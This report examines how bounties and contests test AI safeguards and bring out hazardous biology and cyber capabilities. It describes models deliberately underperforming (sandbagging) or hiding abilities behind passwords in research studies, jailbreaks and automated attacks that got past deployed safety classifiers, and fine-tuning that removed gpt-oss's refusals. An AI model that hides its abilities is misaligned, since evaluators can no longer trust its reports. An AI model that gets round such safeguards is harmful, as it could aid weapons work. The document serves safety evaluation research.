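Accurate answers to every question would still cover only a small part of a weapons project. A model could answer all five questions in the GPT-5.5 bounty correctly and still be almost certain to fail in a longer project. If it could correctly answer only 55% of similar questions, it would get all five right about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). In a project with ten steps, each of which needed a correct answer, it would get every step right about one time in 400 (0.55¹⁰ ≈ 0.0025).

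In a real project, a user can ask again, compare answers and correct mistakes, which makes success more likely. But the user may not recognise a wrong answer, and mistakes at one step can spoil later ones. Five isolated questions cannot show how well a model would help someone recover from a failed attempt.

Sharma and colleagues used a similar calculation to estimate how much their safeguards would hinder an attacker. Based on the most successful entrant, they assumed a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and a 40% chance of a partial one. An attacker who needed ten detailed answers in a row would get them about 0.6% of the time. They concluded that the safeguards might reduce uplift by several orders of magnitude in long processes. They called the calculation illustrative, since it treats the steps as independent and equally difficult.

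An organiser could also make the same system look strong or weak by picking different questions. In the prototype test, only four reports contained an adequate answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 contained one to the easiest. Sharma and colleagues recommend questions that a malicious user would really need answered. But they chose questions that were not themselves information hazards, so that hundreds of people could safely see them, and this probably excludes some of the most important ones.

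A bounty that requires a model to answer a fixed list of questions from a fresh chat does not measure the sustained help that some worrying users seek. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* describes a researcher who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks to plan bird flu studies, analyse data and interpret experiments. Anthropic estimated that Claude gave only limited uplift, and its classifiers had kept the researcher from using its more capable models.

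### What the bounties were built to test

The companies designed these bounties to test safeguards, so these limits are not a failing. Anthropic's stated aims for its current programme are to find universal jailbreaks, keep checking how well its safeguards work, test its monitoring, and give people a single legitimate channel for reporting jailbreaks that are already public. They do not include measuring the model's biological ability.

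The open demo worked well as a test of safeguards. If Anthropic had picked 20 of the 339 participants at random, it would have had only about a 6% chance of including the team that found the universal jailbreak, and about a 22% chance of including any of the four that cleared every level. Experienced invitees would probably have done better than a random 20. Still, the demo is better evidence for using a large crowd than the hacking contests of March 2025. Time also mattered, since nobody would have fully succeeded in a five-day test.

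The prototype test's entrants spent at least about as many hours as the demo's, but they faced different questions and a system strict enough to refuse nearly half of ordinary traffic. These differences are reasons not to credit openness alone for the demo's success where the prototype test had failed.

Breaking the demo was also easier than a real attack would be. Entrants learned at once from the grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in ordinary use it could have investigated suspicious accounts and fixed weaknesses as they appeared. Both differences make the safeguard look weaker than it would be in practice, which is safer than making it look stronger.

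Anthropic then built a better safeguard. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) credits HackerOne with supporting the human testing, and thanks AISI, its American counterpart CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking various versions. After more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, Anthropic reported one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. The new system refused 0.05% of harmless requests in a month of use. OpenAI also cites internal and external jailbreak testing, and the fixes that followed, as evidence that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol. That is the company's own assessment, and external testing includes more than bounties.

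A failure to break safeguards quickly becomes outdated, even as evidence about the safeguards themselves. A few months after Anthropic reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of its new system, Zhu and colleagues ran their automated attack against the company's deployed classifiers. The attack got past them on 92% to 100% of a small set of harmful biology prompts, depending on the model.

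Bounty entries can help measure capability if researchers test them further. Of the 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tested, 15 came from Anthropic's bounty. The researchers compared performance on questions with known answers, with and without each jailbreak, to see how much ability each one left intact. Outsiders cannot easily repeat this, because Anthropic's rules forbid participants to disclose their jailbreaks without permission. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that developers take a more direct approach by giving researchers access to helpful-only models.

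## What can outsiders not test without access to the model's weights?

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its output. Anyone who has them can run the model without filters, train it further and examine its internal workings. Most outsiders can only send questions to a closed model through its public interface, unless the developer gives them more access. This limits their testing most in biology and chemistry, where models with safeguards often refuse to answer.

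### Five levels of access

| Access | What the tester can do | What the tester can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Send prompts to the product as sold | What an ordinary user can get from it that day |
| Filters off | Send prompts without separate programs blocking them | What the model itself is willing to answer |
| Helpful-only model | Put hazardous questions to a version that attempts them | What the model can do with good prompts, tools and a harness |
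| Fine-tuning | Train the model further, usually on the developer's servers | Whether training brings out abilities that prompting missed |
| Full weights | Copy, alter and inspect the model | What a determined owner could make of it, and whether its internal activity hints at hidden ability |

A developer can switch off filters for one tester because they are separate programs, but the model may still refuse because refusal training changes its weights. Testers need a helpful-only version to get past both.

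Testing through the public interface shows how a system behaves in practice. For this reason, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should always have at least black-box access, in which they see only a system's outputs. But companies keep changing their products. For *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, SecureBio put 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless, to 52 models. Over three months, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of hazardous prompts rose by almost 30% after Google added a filter, while GPT-5.5 Pro began refusing fewer. In a contest lasting that long, early and late entrants could face different safeguards under the same model name.

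*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues for white-box access, an unrestricted view of a system's internal workings. This access lets evaluators search for weaknesses automatically, study what causes a behaviour and use fine-tuning to find dormant abilities. SecureBio now asks developers for model versions without filters or safety training, but for GPT-5.5 it had a version with only the filters removed.

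### SecureBio's week with GPT-5.5

SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with OpenAI's biological filters off. SecureBio tested the later version on four sets of questions. The model scored 52.0% on practical virology, 56.2% on molecular biology, 64.7% on work with especially worrying human pathogens, and 53.2% on knowledge that only a handful of experts have. It refused no questions in the first two sets, 0.1% in the third and 4.9% in the fourth. It outscored every human expert on the first three sets and all but one on the fourth, and that expert had answered only two questions.

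Having the filters off was nearly enough for these questions. The agent tasks, in which the model used tools to solve a problem, were harder to test. ABC-Bench has three such tasks: designing DNA fragments, evading the software that screens DNA orders, and programming a laboratory robot. GPT-5.5 matched or beat GPT-5.4 on all three and did better than the median expert, but it wholly or partly refused in 23% of its attempts at the screening-evasion task.

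The second set, ABLE, has nine tasks drawn from a protein-design project that could be used for good or harm. GPT-5.5 refused often on most of them. After correcting for refusals, SecureBio judged it about level with other leading models, but warned that the small number of remaining attempts made it difficult to draw conclusions. On one task, every attempt included a refusal, so the score could not be corrected. Some refusals also contained much of the answer, so the raw score on several tasks was higher than the share of attempts without a refusal.

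Three specialists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience also talked with the two versions for about 22 hours. They thought the scientific reasoning was strong. Given a set of samples and a research aim, the later version proposed experiments that largely matched those in an unpublished study. It also misread some papers, and in one case defended its mistake until an expert pointed it out. But refusals made it hard to assess the models' knowledge in two of the three specialists' fields, both in virology. The specialists did not systematically try to jailbreak the models.

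Because SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with its filters off, it could not say how well the model would refuse hazardous prompts once OpenAI released it. GPT-5.5 refused fewer of the hazardous BioTIER prompts than GPT-5.4 had, but GPT-5.4 had been running with its filters on. Testers need the finished product to measure safety, in addition to an unguarded version to measure ability.

### How much a refusal hides

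Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 questions and gets 8 of the other 10 right. Its raw score, which treats refusals as failures, is 8%. Its refusal-corrected score, which counts only the questions it answered, is 80%. Its true ability on the set could be anywhere from 8%, if it would have got all the refused questions wrong, to 98%, if it would have got them all right.

In general, if a model answers *A* of *N* questions and gets *C* right:

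lowest possible ability = *C* ÷ *N*

highest possible ability = (*C* + *N* − *A*) ÷ *N*

The gap between the two is (*N* − *A*) ÷ *N*, which is simply the share of questions that the model refused.

The 80% figure is right only if the model would do as well on the questions it refused as on the ones it answered. There is little reason to expect this, since a model tends to refuse the most hazardous questions, which may be harder or easier than the rest. If it would get 40% of the refused questions right, its true ability is 44%. The sample is also small. Even if the model had refused at random, 8 right answers out of 10 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

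Scores corrected for refusals can be misleading. On SecureBio's pathogen questions, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4 both beat GPT-5.5's corrected score of 64.7%. But GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the questions, so its true ability could lie anywhere in a range 35 points wide. Opus 4 refused over 90%, so its range is more than 90 points wide. GPT-5.5's range is 0.1 points wide. Only GPT-5.5's score is a good guide to ability, so nobody can rank the three models from these results.

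Refusals make it hard to score a contest on a guarded model. If the prize goes to the highest raw score, entrants can win by getting past refusals without drawing out any more skill. If the score counts only the questions the model answers, an entrant could get one easy question right, let the model refuse the other 99, and score 100%. A helpful-only model, which isn't trained to refuse, would largely remove the problem.

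### What fine-tuning adds

A model can also do badly without refusing. It may be imitating mediocre writing from its training data or sandbagging, which means concealing what it can do. In either case, fine-tuning on a few good examples may be enough to make the model use an ability it already has.

To check whether this works, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, using a method that *The Elicitation Game* later adopted. The models imitated a much weaker one when the prompt lacked a password. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden performance without using the password.

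On tasks with long answers, such as programming, training on a single good example was often enough to recover most of a model's hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one kind of problem could also unlock others, even ones locked with a different password. Poor examples worked less well, no matter how many the researchers used. Without good examples, they could still often recover the ability by rewarding the model's better attempts, as long as they could recognise a good answer. They warned that fine-tuning may be unreliable when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people writing the examples.

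*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) set two teams against each other using models of the same kind. One team prepared five models, two of which secretly underperformed, and gave some of the five harmless quirks, such as too many double negatives, to mislead the other team. The second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity to work out which models were underperforming. It identified one of the two underperformers, missed the other, and wrongly flagged all three of the remaining models.

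The second team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and it classified two of the five correctly, which is still worse than chance. Training on one correct demonstration of a task restored both underperformers to full performance. But training sometimes raised the honest models' scores too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been deliberately underperforming.

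When a model scores higher after a little training, someone measuring danger can mostly ignore why it scored lower before, because the higher score measures what the model can do with that training. The danger also depends on who could train the model. A thief who stole the weights could do it, as could anyone with an open-weight model, but a user of a closed product could do it only if the company offered fine-tuning.

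The two experiments disagree on whether training a model on one task restores hidden performance on another. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on one kind of problem unlocked others. Taylor and colleagues found that training on a different task did not restore performance on the hidden one, perhaps because their models underperformed only on selected tasks. Training the models not to refuse did not work either. If Taylor and colleagues' result holds generally, a tester needs at least one correct example of the task being tested. Such an example is easy to supply in mathematics, but in a hazardous area of biology somebody would have to write out a correct solution, which would itself be an information hazard.

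Both results come from models that researchers had deliberately locked, and Taylor and colleagues caution that such models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform on their own. Their two underperforming models were also both built from the same base model, Llama 3.3 70B.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They imagined an attacker who had technical skill and at least a million dollars for computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe prompts, which brought its refusal rate close to 0% while preserving its general abilities. They then trained one version with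 a web browser to improve at biology, and another on 264 capture-the-flag exercises to improve at hacking.

On a set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused them all, while the fine-tuned biology version passed the experts' rough baseline of 20%. The fine-tuned version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, its average score was about the same as o3's.

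Training barely improved the model's hacking. The original model had never refused the cyber tests, and the gain on professional-level exercises was within the margin of error. The browser didn't help much either. Every model scored zero on simulated networks unless it received hints. Other elicitation methods added at most four percentage points. The model mostly failed because it managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early, problems that had little to do with security.

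OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned models had not reached the High threshold in either biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. OpenAI released the original models and kept the fine-tuned ones private.

An outsider who could test only the released model, with its refusals, would have badly underestimated its ability in biology but judged its hacking ability about right. This is weaker evidence that testers need the weights than it seems, because Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to removing refusals and training the model to use the browser. A tester with a helpful-only version and a browser might have found much of the same ability without access to the weights.

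Wallace and colleagues were also a single team using simple harnesses and fairly small training sets, and they acknowledged that they might not have reached the model's maximum capability. Unlike most such claims, theirs can be checked, because anyone with enough money can download gpt-oss and try to do better.

### Running the contest on an open-weight model

An organiser who chose an open-weight model would not need to ask a developer for access. Every entrant could have all five levels of access, and the model would stay the same throughout the contest. Safeguards would interfere less, since the most cautious open-weight model SecureBio tested refused fewer than half of the hazardous BioTIER prompts. An open-weight model could also be cheap to run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts the cost of one long run on a simulated network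 at about $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro and $85 for Claude Opus 4.6.

The drawback is that the best open-weight models are weaker than the best closed ones. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the average lag since January at four months. The gap on Epoch's index of general ability was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag varies by task. Epoch's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

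AISI found that two leading Chinese models lagged four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. On a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the strongest closed models on cyber tasks. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests.

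AISI made no special effort to elicit the open models' best performance and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. A contest could correct that, but better elicitation may not close the gap. The Decoder reports that in a later joint test by AISI and CAISI, the open-weight Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks.

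If entrants got an open-weight model to do something dangerous, the newest closed models could probably do it too, but a failure would be much weaker evidence about the closed models. In April 2026, AISI saw two of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had ever recorded, from the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A contest on the open models available that month could have missed both. AISI cautions against generalizing from its cyber results to other abilities, so the figure of four to seven months is not an estimate for biology.

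A contest on an open model could still help test a closed one, because the closed model's developer could run the winning harness on its own model or reuse the winner's training examples. The danger is that the winning method would immediately work on a model that anyone can download. A company can fix a weakness that a bounty hunter finds in its closed model, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall it from people who already have copies.

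### What OpenAI's Kaggle contest allowed

On the day it released the gpt-oss models, OpenAI opened a public contest to find unreported flaws in the smaller one. Infosecurity Magazine (2025) reports that the contest ran until 26 August on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, with a prize fund of $500,000. *Red‑Teaming Challenge* (Sculley, Marks and Howard, 2025) lists nine topics: reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the task properly), deception, hidden motivations, sabotage, inappropriate use of tools, leaking data, sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), behaving differently when tested, and problems with the model's written reasoning.

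None of the nine is about CBRN weapons or how well the model could attack a computer system for a malicious user. Sandbagging comes closest to hazardous capability, but it is treated as a fault in the model's behaviour. OpenAI let entrants inspect the weights but not retrain or alter them. This ruled out the method its own staff had used to estimate the worst case, even though the model was open-weight.

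In *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, Weedon (2025) criticised the contest for giving little emphasis to familiar harms such as misinformation, and noted that OpenAI's own worst-case study focused narrowly on biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI thus tested the most hazardous abilities itself and gave the public other questions. This division fits the contest's publication rules, which a successful entry on biological weapons could hardly have followed safely. Each team had to explain its method in a write-up and could keep its findings private only until the deadline.

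The contest's rules page lists 5,555 entrants and 207 submissions, but these figures probably date from before the deadline. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), an announcement by the research centre of one successful team, gives more than 5,900 participants, with over 600 in the ranking. Durner, in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, also reports more than 600 submissions. Palisade had offered $7,500 and drawn seven AI agents. OpenAI offered 67 times as much and used a model that anyone could run on a good laptop. Together, the two contests suggest that organisers can attract enough entrants if the prize is large and the model is easy to access.

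### Why developers keep closed weights from contestants

Giving a closed model's weights to contestants would come close to releasing them publicly. AISI notes that once people can download a model's weights, they can remove its safeguards, share copies and run it where nobody can monitor them. The developer loses these controls permanently, and a confidentiality agreement would only let it sue whoever leaked the weights.

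The risk also grows with every entrant. If each of 50 teams had an independent 1% chance of leaking the weights, through theft, carelessness or intent, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. A leak would expose everything the model can do, including abilities unrelated to the contest, and rival companies would get the developer's product for free. Few prize contests could produce information worth that much to the developer.

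Contestants could do most of what they need without holding the weights. A developer could let them query a helpful-only model and submit training examples for fine-tuning on the developer's own servers, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* describes ways to give auditors deeper access without leaks. The developer would still control who took part, how much computing they got and what they could try. Entrants fine-tuning the model for a hazardous task would also need correct training examples and a safe way to tell whether the model had succeeded.

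## How can a contest be scored if no one may produce the hazard?

An organiser who can't ask entrants to make a dangerous pathogen has to score a proxy task instead, a harmless task on which success should indicate success on the hazardous one. Evaluators have used expert questions, comparison with answers from a model without safeguards, laboratory work with safe materials, and attacks on simulated networks. Each of these is a less valid measure of the hazardous ability than a completed attack would be.

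### Expert questions close to the hazard

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio also gave to GPT-5.5, is one of the most widely used question sets in biology. A typical question describes a virology experiment that has gone wrong and lists several possible changes, and the model must pick the ones that matter. The test's 322 questions, by SecureBio's count, cover methods that could be used for good or harm but leave out overtly hazardous material. Experts write the questions and the answer key in advance, so a program can mark the answers and nobody has to judge a dangerous reply.

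The test is hard for people. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a critique published by Epoch AI, reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. The marking adds to the difficulty because a candidate gets credit only for selecting every correct answer and no wrong one. Suppose each question had five statements to judge, and a candidate had the same independent chance of judging each one correctly. A virologist who was right about 74% of statements would get 22% of the questions right (0.74⁵), and a model that was right about 88% would get 53% (0.88⁵), roughly what GPT-5.5 scored. A 14-point gap in accuracy on individual statements would become a 31-point gap in the score. The wider gap helps an organiser rank entrants, but it doesn't show that the model knows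 more than twice as much as the virologists.

Two scores on VCT are not always comparable either. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of non-experts working with AI, also marked answers by edit distance, which gives partial credit by counting how many selections someone would have to add or remove to reach the correct set. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts the full test at 279 questions and reports a score on only the 107 that need no images.

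VCT's questions, like those in the bounties, cover only a small part of a real project. SecureBio's Bryce Cai explained in a 2025 talk, *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, that each test should measure one specific capability and that VCT covers only single exchanges. The questions also come from experts, who know which details to mention. A novice might describe the problem badly, leave out the detail that matters and misread the reply.

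In a contest, entrants who could see the questions could build the answers into their harnesses, so the organiser would have to keep the questions secret and run every entry itself.

### Comparison with an unguarded model's answer

Many hazardous questions have no short answer that a program could check against a key. For its public jailbreaking demo in February 2025, Anthropic used Claude to grade each answer by comparing it with one from a model without safeguards.

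The marker refused to mark about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those on the fourth question. Anthropic estimated that about 1% of the refused submissions on that question would have passed if a helpful-only model had marked them after some extra processing. Across all submissions, 0.26% would have had a different outcome on a rerun. Most entrants got round a refusal by asking for another marking, and Anthropic re-marked the work of the two people who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth.

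An error rate of 0.26% is small, but its effect depends on the kind of error. Wrongly rejecting a good answer does little damage if the entrant can try again, but wrongly passing a bad one is permanent, and repeated attempts make it more likely. If a marker passed one bad answer in a thousand, an entrant who submitted a thousand bad answers would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through. A person should therefore check every winning entry, however accurate the automatic marker is.

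This method suits a test of safeguards better than an elicitation contest. The score measures how closely an answer resembles the unguarded model's, so nobody can score higher than the reference. An entrant who reached a better answer by another route might fail, even though the purpose of an elicitation contest is to find such answers. Somebody also has to produce and store the reference answers, which become more hazardous as the questions become more realistic.

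The marker's immediate verdicts can also give entrants a large advantage over a real attacker. Suppose a model answers a hazardous question correctly one time in five. Ten attempts will include at least one correct answer 89% of the time, but an attacker who can't tell which answer is correct and picks one at random will be right only 20% of the time. A reliable marker shows the entrant which answer is correct, so the score overstates what the attacker could do with the model alone. The entrant also gets a confirmed answer to a hazardous question.

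An organiser could limit the number of submissions or announce the marks only after the contest closes. Either rule would make the contest less effective, since people improve a harness largely by changing something and checking the score. As a compromise, the organiser could mark harmless practice questions immediately and withhold the marks on the sensitive ones.

### Harmless work in a real laboratory

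Neither kind of marking shows whether a person could carry out what a model recommends. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest public trial to test this in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The trial ran for eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions.

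The researchers made the work safe by choosing unrelated materials, including human cells that had tested negative for pathogens, a harmless strain of bacteria and a virus that does not cause disease. Someone who completed every task would not have made anything dangerous.

Instruments did most of the scoring. Participants handed in samples under code numbers, two couriers mixed the samples from both groups, and the staff who measured them did not know who had used a model. Even so, the researchers had to change some standards. On the second day they added an easier standard for measuring small volumes of liquid, because few participants had met the original one. After the trial, but before learning who was in which group, they lowered the threshold for producing the virus, because they had supplied too little material for anyone to reach the original threshold. Scientists can justify such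 changes in a trial, but competitors for a prize would probably dispute them.

The main measure was completion of a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%), a difference well within chance. On growing cells alone, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so models could have somewhat reduced people's chance of success or more than doubled it.

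The results for individual steps were more informative. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of people with models than without completed the step. A contest that rewarded only the full sequence would have recorded nine successes and treated the other 144 people as equal. Scoring by steps would separate them better, although completing an extra step matters less if the person would always have failed at a later one.

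Proxies of this kind can overstate uplift if the task is too simple or if the organiser supplies a laboratory that an attacker would have to acquire. They can also understate it, because a study is short and its participants are less motivated than a real attacker. Ho and Berg had warned of both errors before the trial began. Participants in the trial worked in a fully equipped laboratory, on separate and partly simplified tasks, for a fixed eight weeks. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

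### How many people a laboratory contest needs

Few people finish such tasks, so a study needs a lot of participants to detect an improvement. Suppose 5% of people complete a sequence unaided and organisers want to know whether a model raises this to 10%. They accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference that does not exist, and they want an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80% power). With *p*₁ and *p*₂ as the two completion rates and *p̄* as their average, the number of people in each group is:

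*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 0.05 and 0.10, the formula gives (0.730 + 0.312)² ÷ 0.0025, or about 435 people per group and 870 in all. That is nearly six times as many as in the trial. If each person attended 39 four-hour sessions, they would spend about 136,000 hours in the laboratory in total.

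The number depends heavily on the size of the rise:

| Completion rises from 5% to | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 7.5% | 1,471 |
| 10% | 435 |
| 15% | 141 |
| 20% | 76 |

With groups of this size, Hong and colleagues could therefore reliably detect a fourfold rise from 5%, but not a doubling. They had planned for much higher completion rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, which would have required only about 75 people per group. Using the rates they observed, they calculated about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models on complete novices, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

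Scoring an easier task reduces the number of participants needed, but not by enough. A study would still need about 202 people per group to detect the difference seen in the cell-growing task, from 55.3% to 68.8%.

These figures are for comparing one set of models with none, but a contest has to compare entrants with one another. If ten teams each built a harness and the organiser tested each one against a single internet-only group, the eleven groups would need 4,785 people. Allowing for the greater risk of a false alarm in ten comparisons would raise that number. Ranking the ten harnesses would take still more people, because they would probably differ less from each other than from the internet-only group.

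An organiser could realistically test only a few leading entries in a laboratory, or could have trained staff carry out the procedures that the entries produce. Cai reports that SecureBio has tried some model-written protocols this way. Using trained staff requires far fewer people because it tests the protocol rather than the novice. But a trained scientist may correct a mistake without noticing, so the method can overestimate how much the protocol would help a beginner.

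### Attacks on simulated networks

In cyber security, a model can carry out a whole attack in a simulation without harming anyone, provided it stays inside the simulation. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

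No expert has to judge the result, because the evaluators can see how far the agent got along a known path. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the 32 steps form nine milestones, so that an agent's progress can be scored continuously. As in the laboratory, partial credit matters because it can distinguish between models that all fail to finish. Before Mythos Preview, no model had completed every step, but some had got much further than others.

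Organisers still have to choose what to count. On the same ten runs, Mythos Preview completed the full attack 30% of the time and an average of 69% of the steps. OpenAI tests models on 15 simulated networks and reports whether a model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). On that measure, a model that succeeds in 10% of attempts would pass 81% of the time. Counting any success makes sense if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, but the success rate per attempt is more relevant if the first failure alerts the defenders.

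Ten attempts also leave a wide margin of error. Three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Chance alone could easily produce the difference between three successes and six. But more attempts are cheap compared with laboratory work. At the $85 or so that AISI gives for a long run of Claude Opus 4.6, 870 runs would cost about $74,000 and would not require anyone to attend 39 sessions.

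Simulated networks make a test less valid because they are easier to attack than most real ones. AISI's simulated network has no active defenders and lacks defensive tools that companies often install, and the agent faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it network access. It could not say how the model would do against well-defended systems.

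A simulation can also make a model look weaker than it is. AISI's second network, Cooling Tower, represents an industrial site. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but got stuck in the ordinary computer systems, not the industrial equipment. The failure therefore revealed little about how well the model could attack such equipment. The newer version finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts a month later.

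The builder of a simulation can make sure that the attack is possible. Organisers who use flaws from real programs often can't, so they may not know the highest possible score. ExploitGym tests whether a model can use each of 898 real flaws to take control of a program, and estimates that only 60–70% of them allow this. A perfect attacker would therefore score about 65%. Epoch AI adjusts for this when it compares models. A contest would need a similar adjustment, or a score of 60% could wrongly suggest that the model had a lot left to learn.

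### Do the proxies track real risk?

Ho and Berg reviewed the biological evaluations of eight AI companies in June 2025 and found them weak evidence that models could enable amateurs to make weapons. Models were already close to top marks on most public question sets, but Ho and Berg argued that a high score may only show that the questions are easier than the real work, while a low score is a good sign that a model adds little risk. They thought VCT was substantially more informative than the other common sets. In one of the others, the model looks for errors that the test's makers have inserted into published protocols, but an attacker could look up the correct version.

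Ho and Berg had two further objections. First, companies disclosed so little about their other tests that outsiders had to trust the results. Anthropic, for example, had set a danger threshold at five times the score of people using only the internet. That group had scored 25%, which would put the threshold at 125%, and Anthropic had not said whether scores could exceed 100%. Second, the tests barely addressed hands-on skill or access to a laboratory, which many sceptics consider the real obstacles. Ho and Berg still agreed with Anthropic's decision to add stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because the tests could not rule out the danger.

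Their claim about poor scores holds only if the testers elicited the model's abilities well, and a contest could help with that. If many teams with different ideas all failed at a proxy that was easier than the real task, the model very probably couldn't do the real task either. If some teams succeeded, the result would do little to settle the dispute about real risk.

That September, Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) responded to similar doubts, without naming Ho and Berg. It described trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, which biodefence experts then graded. Those who had Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans had far fewer critical failures. Anthropic conceded that such trials were "imperfect proxies" but argued that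 they showed the danger was plausible. It also reported a laboratory pilot with eight people, which showed no uplift, though everyone, including those without a model, did surprisingly well at the basic tasks. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is hard to put into words, might be less of a barrier than sceptics supposed. It said it was co-sponsoring a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, with the non-profit Sentinel Bio. The Forum and Sentinel Bio both funded the trial by Hong and colleagues.

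That trial's results on its main measure supported the sceptics. Biology experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of people with models and 12% of those without would complete the core sequence, but about 5% and 7% did. Hong and colleagues concluded that strong results on question sets may overestimate how much models help in a laboratory.

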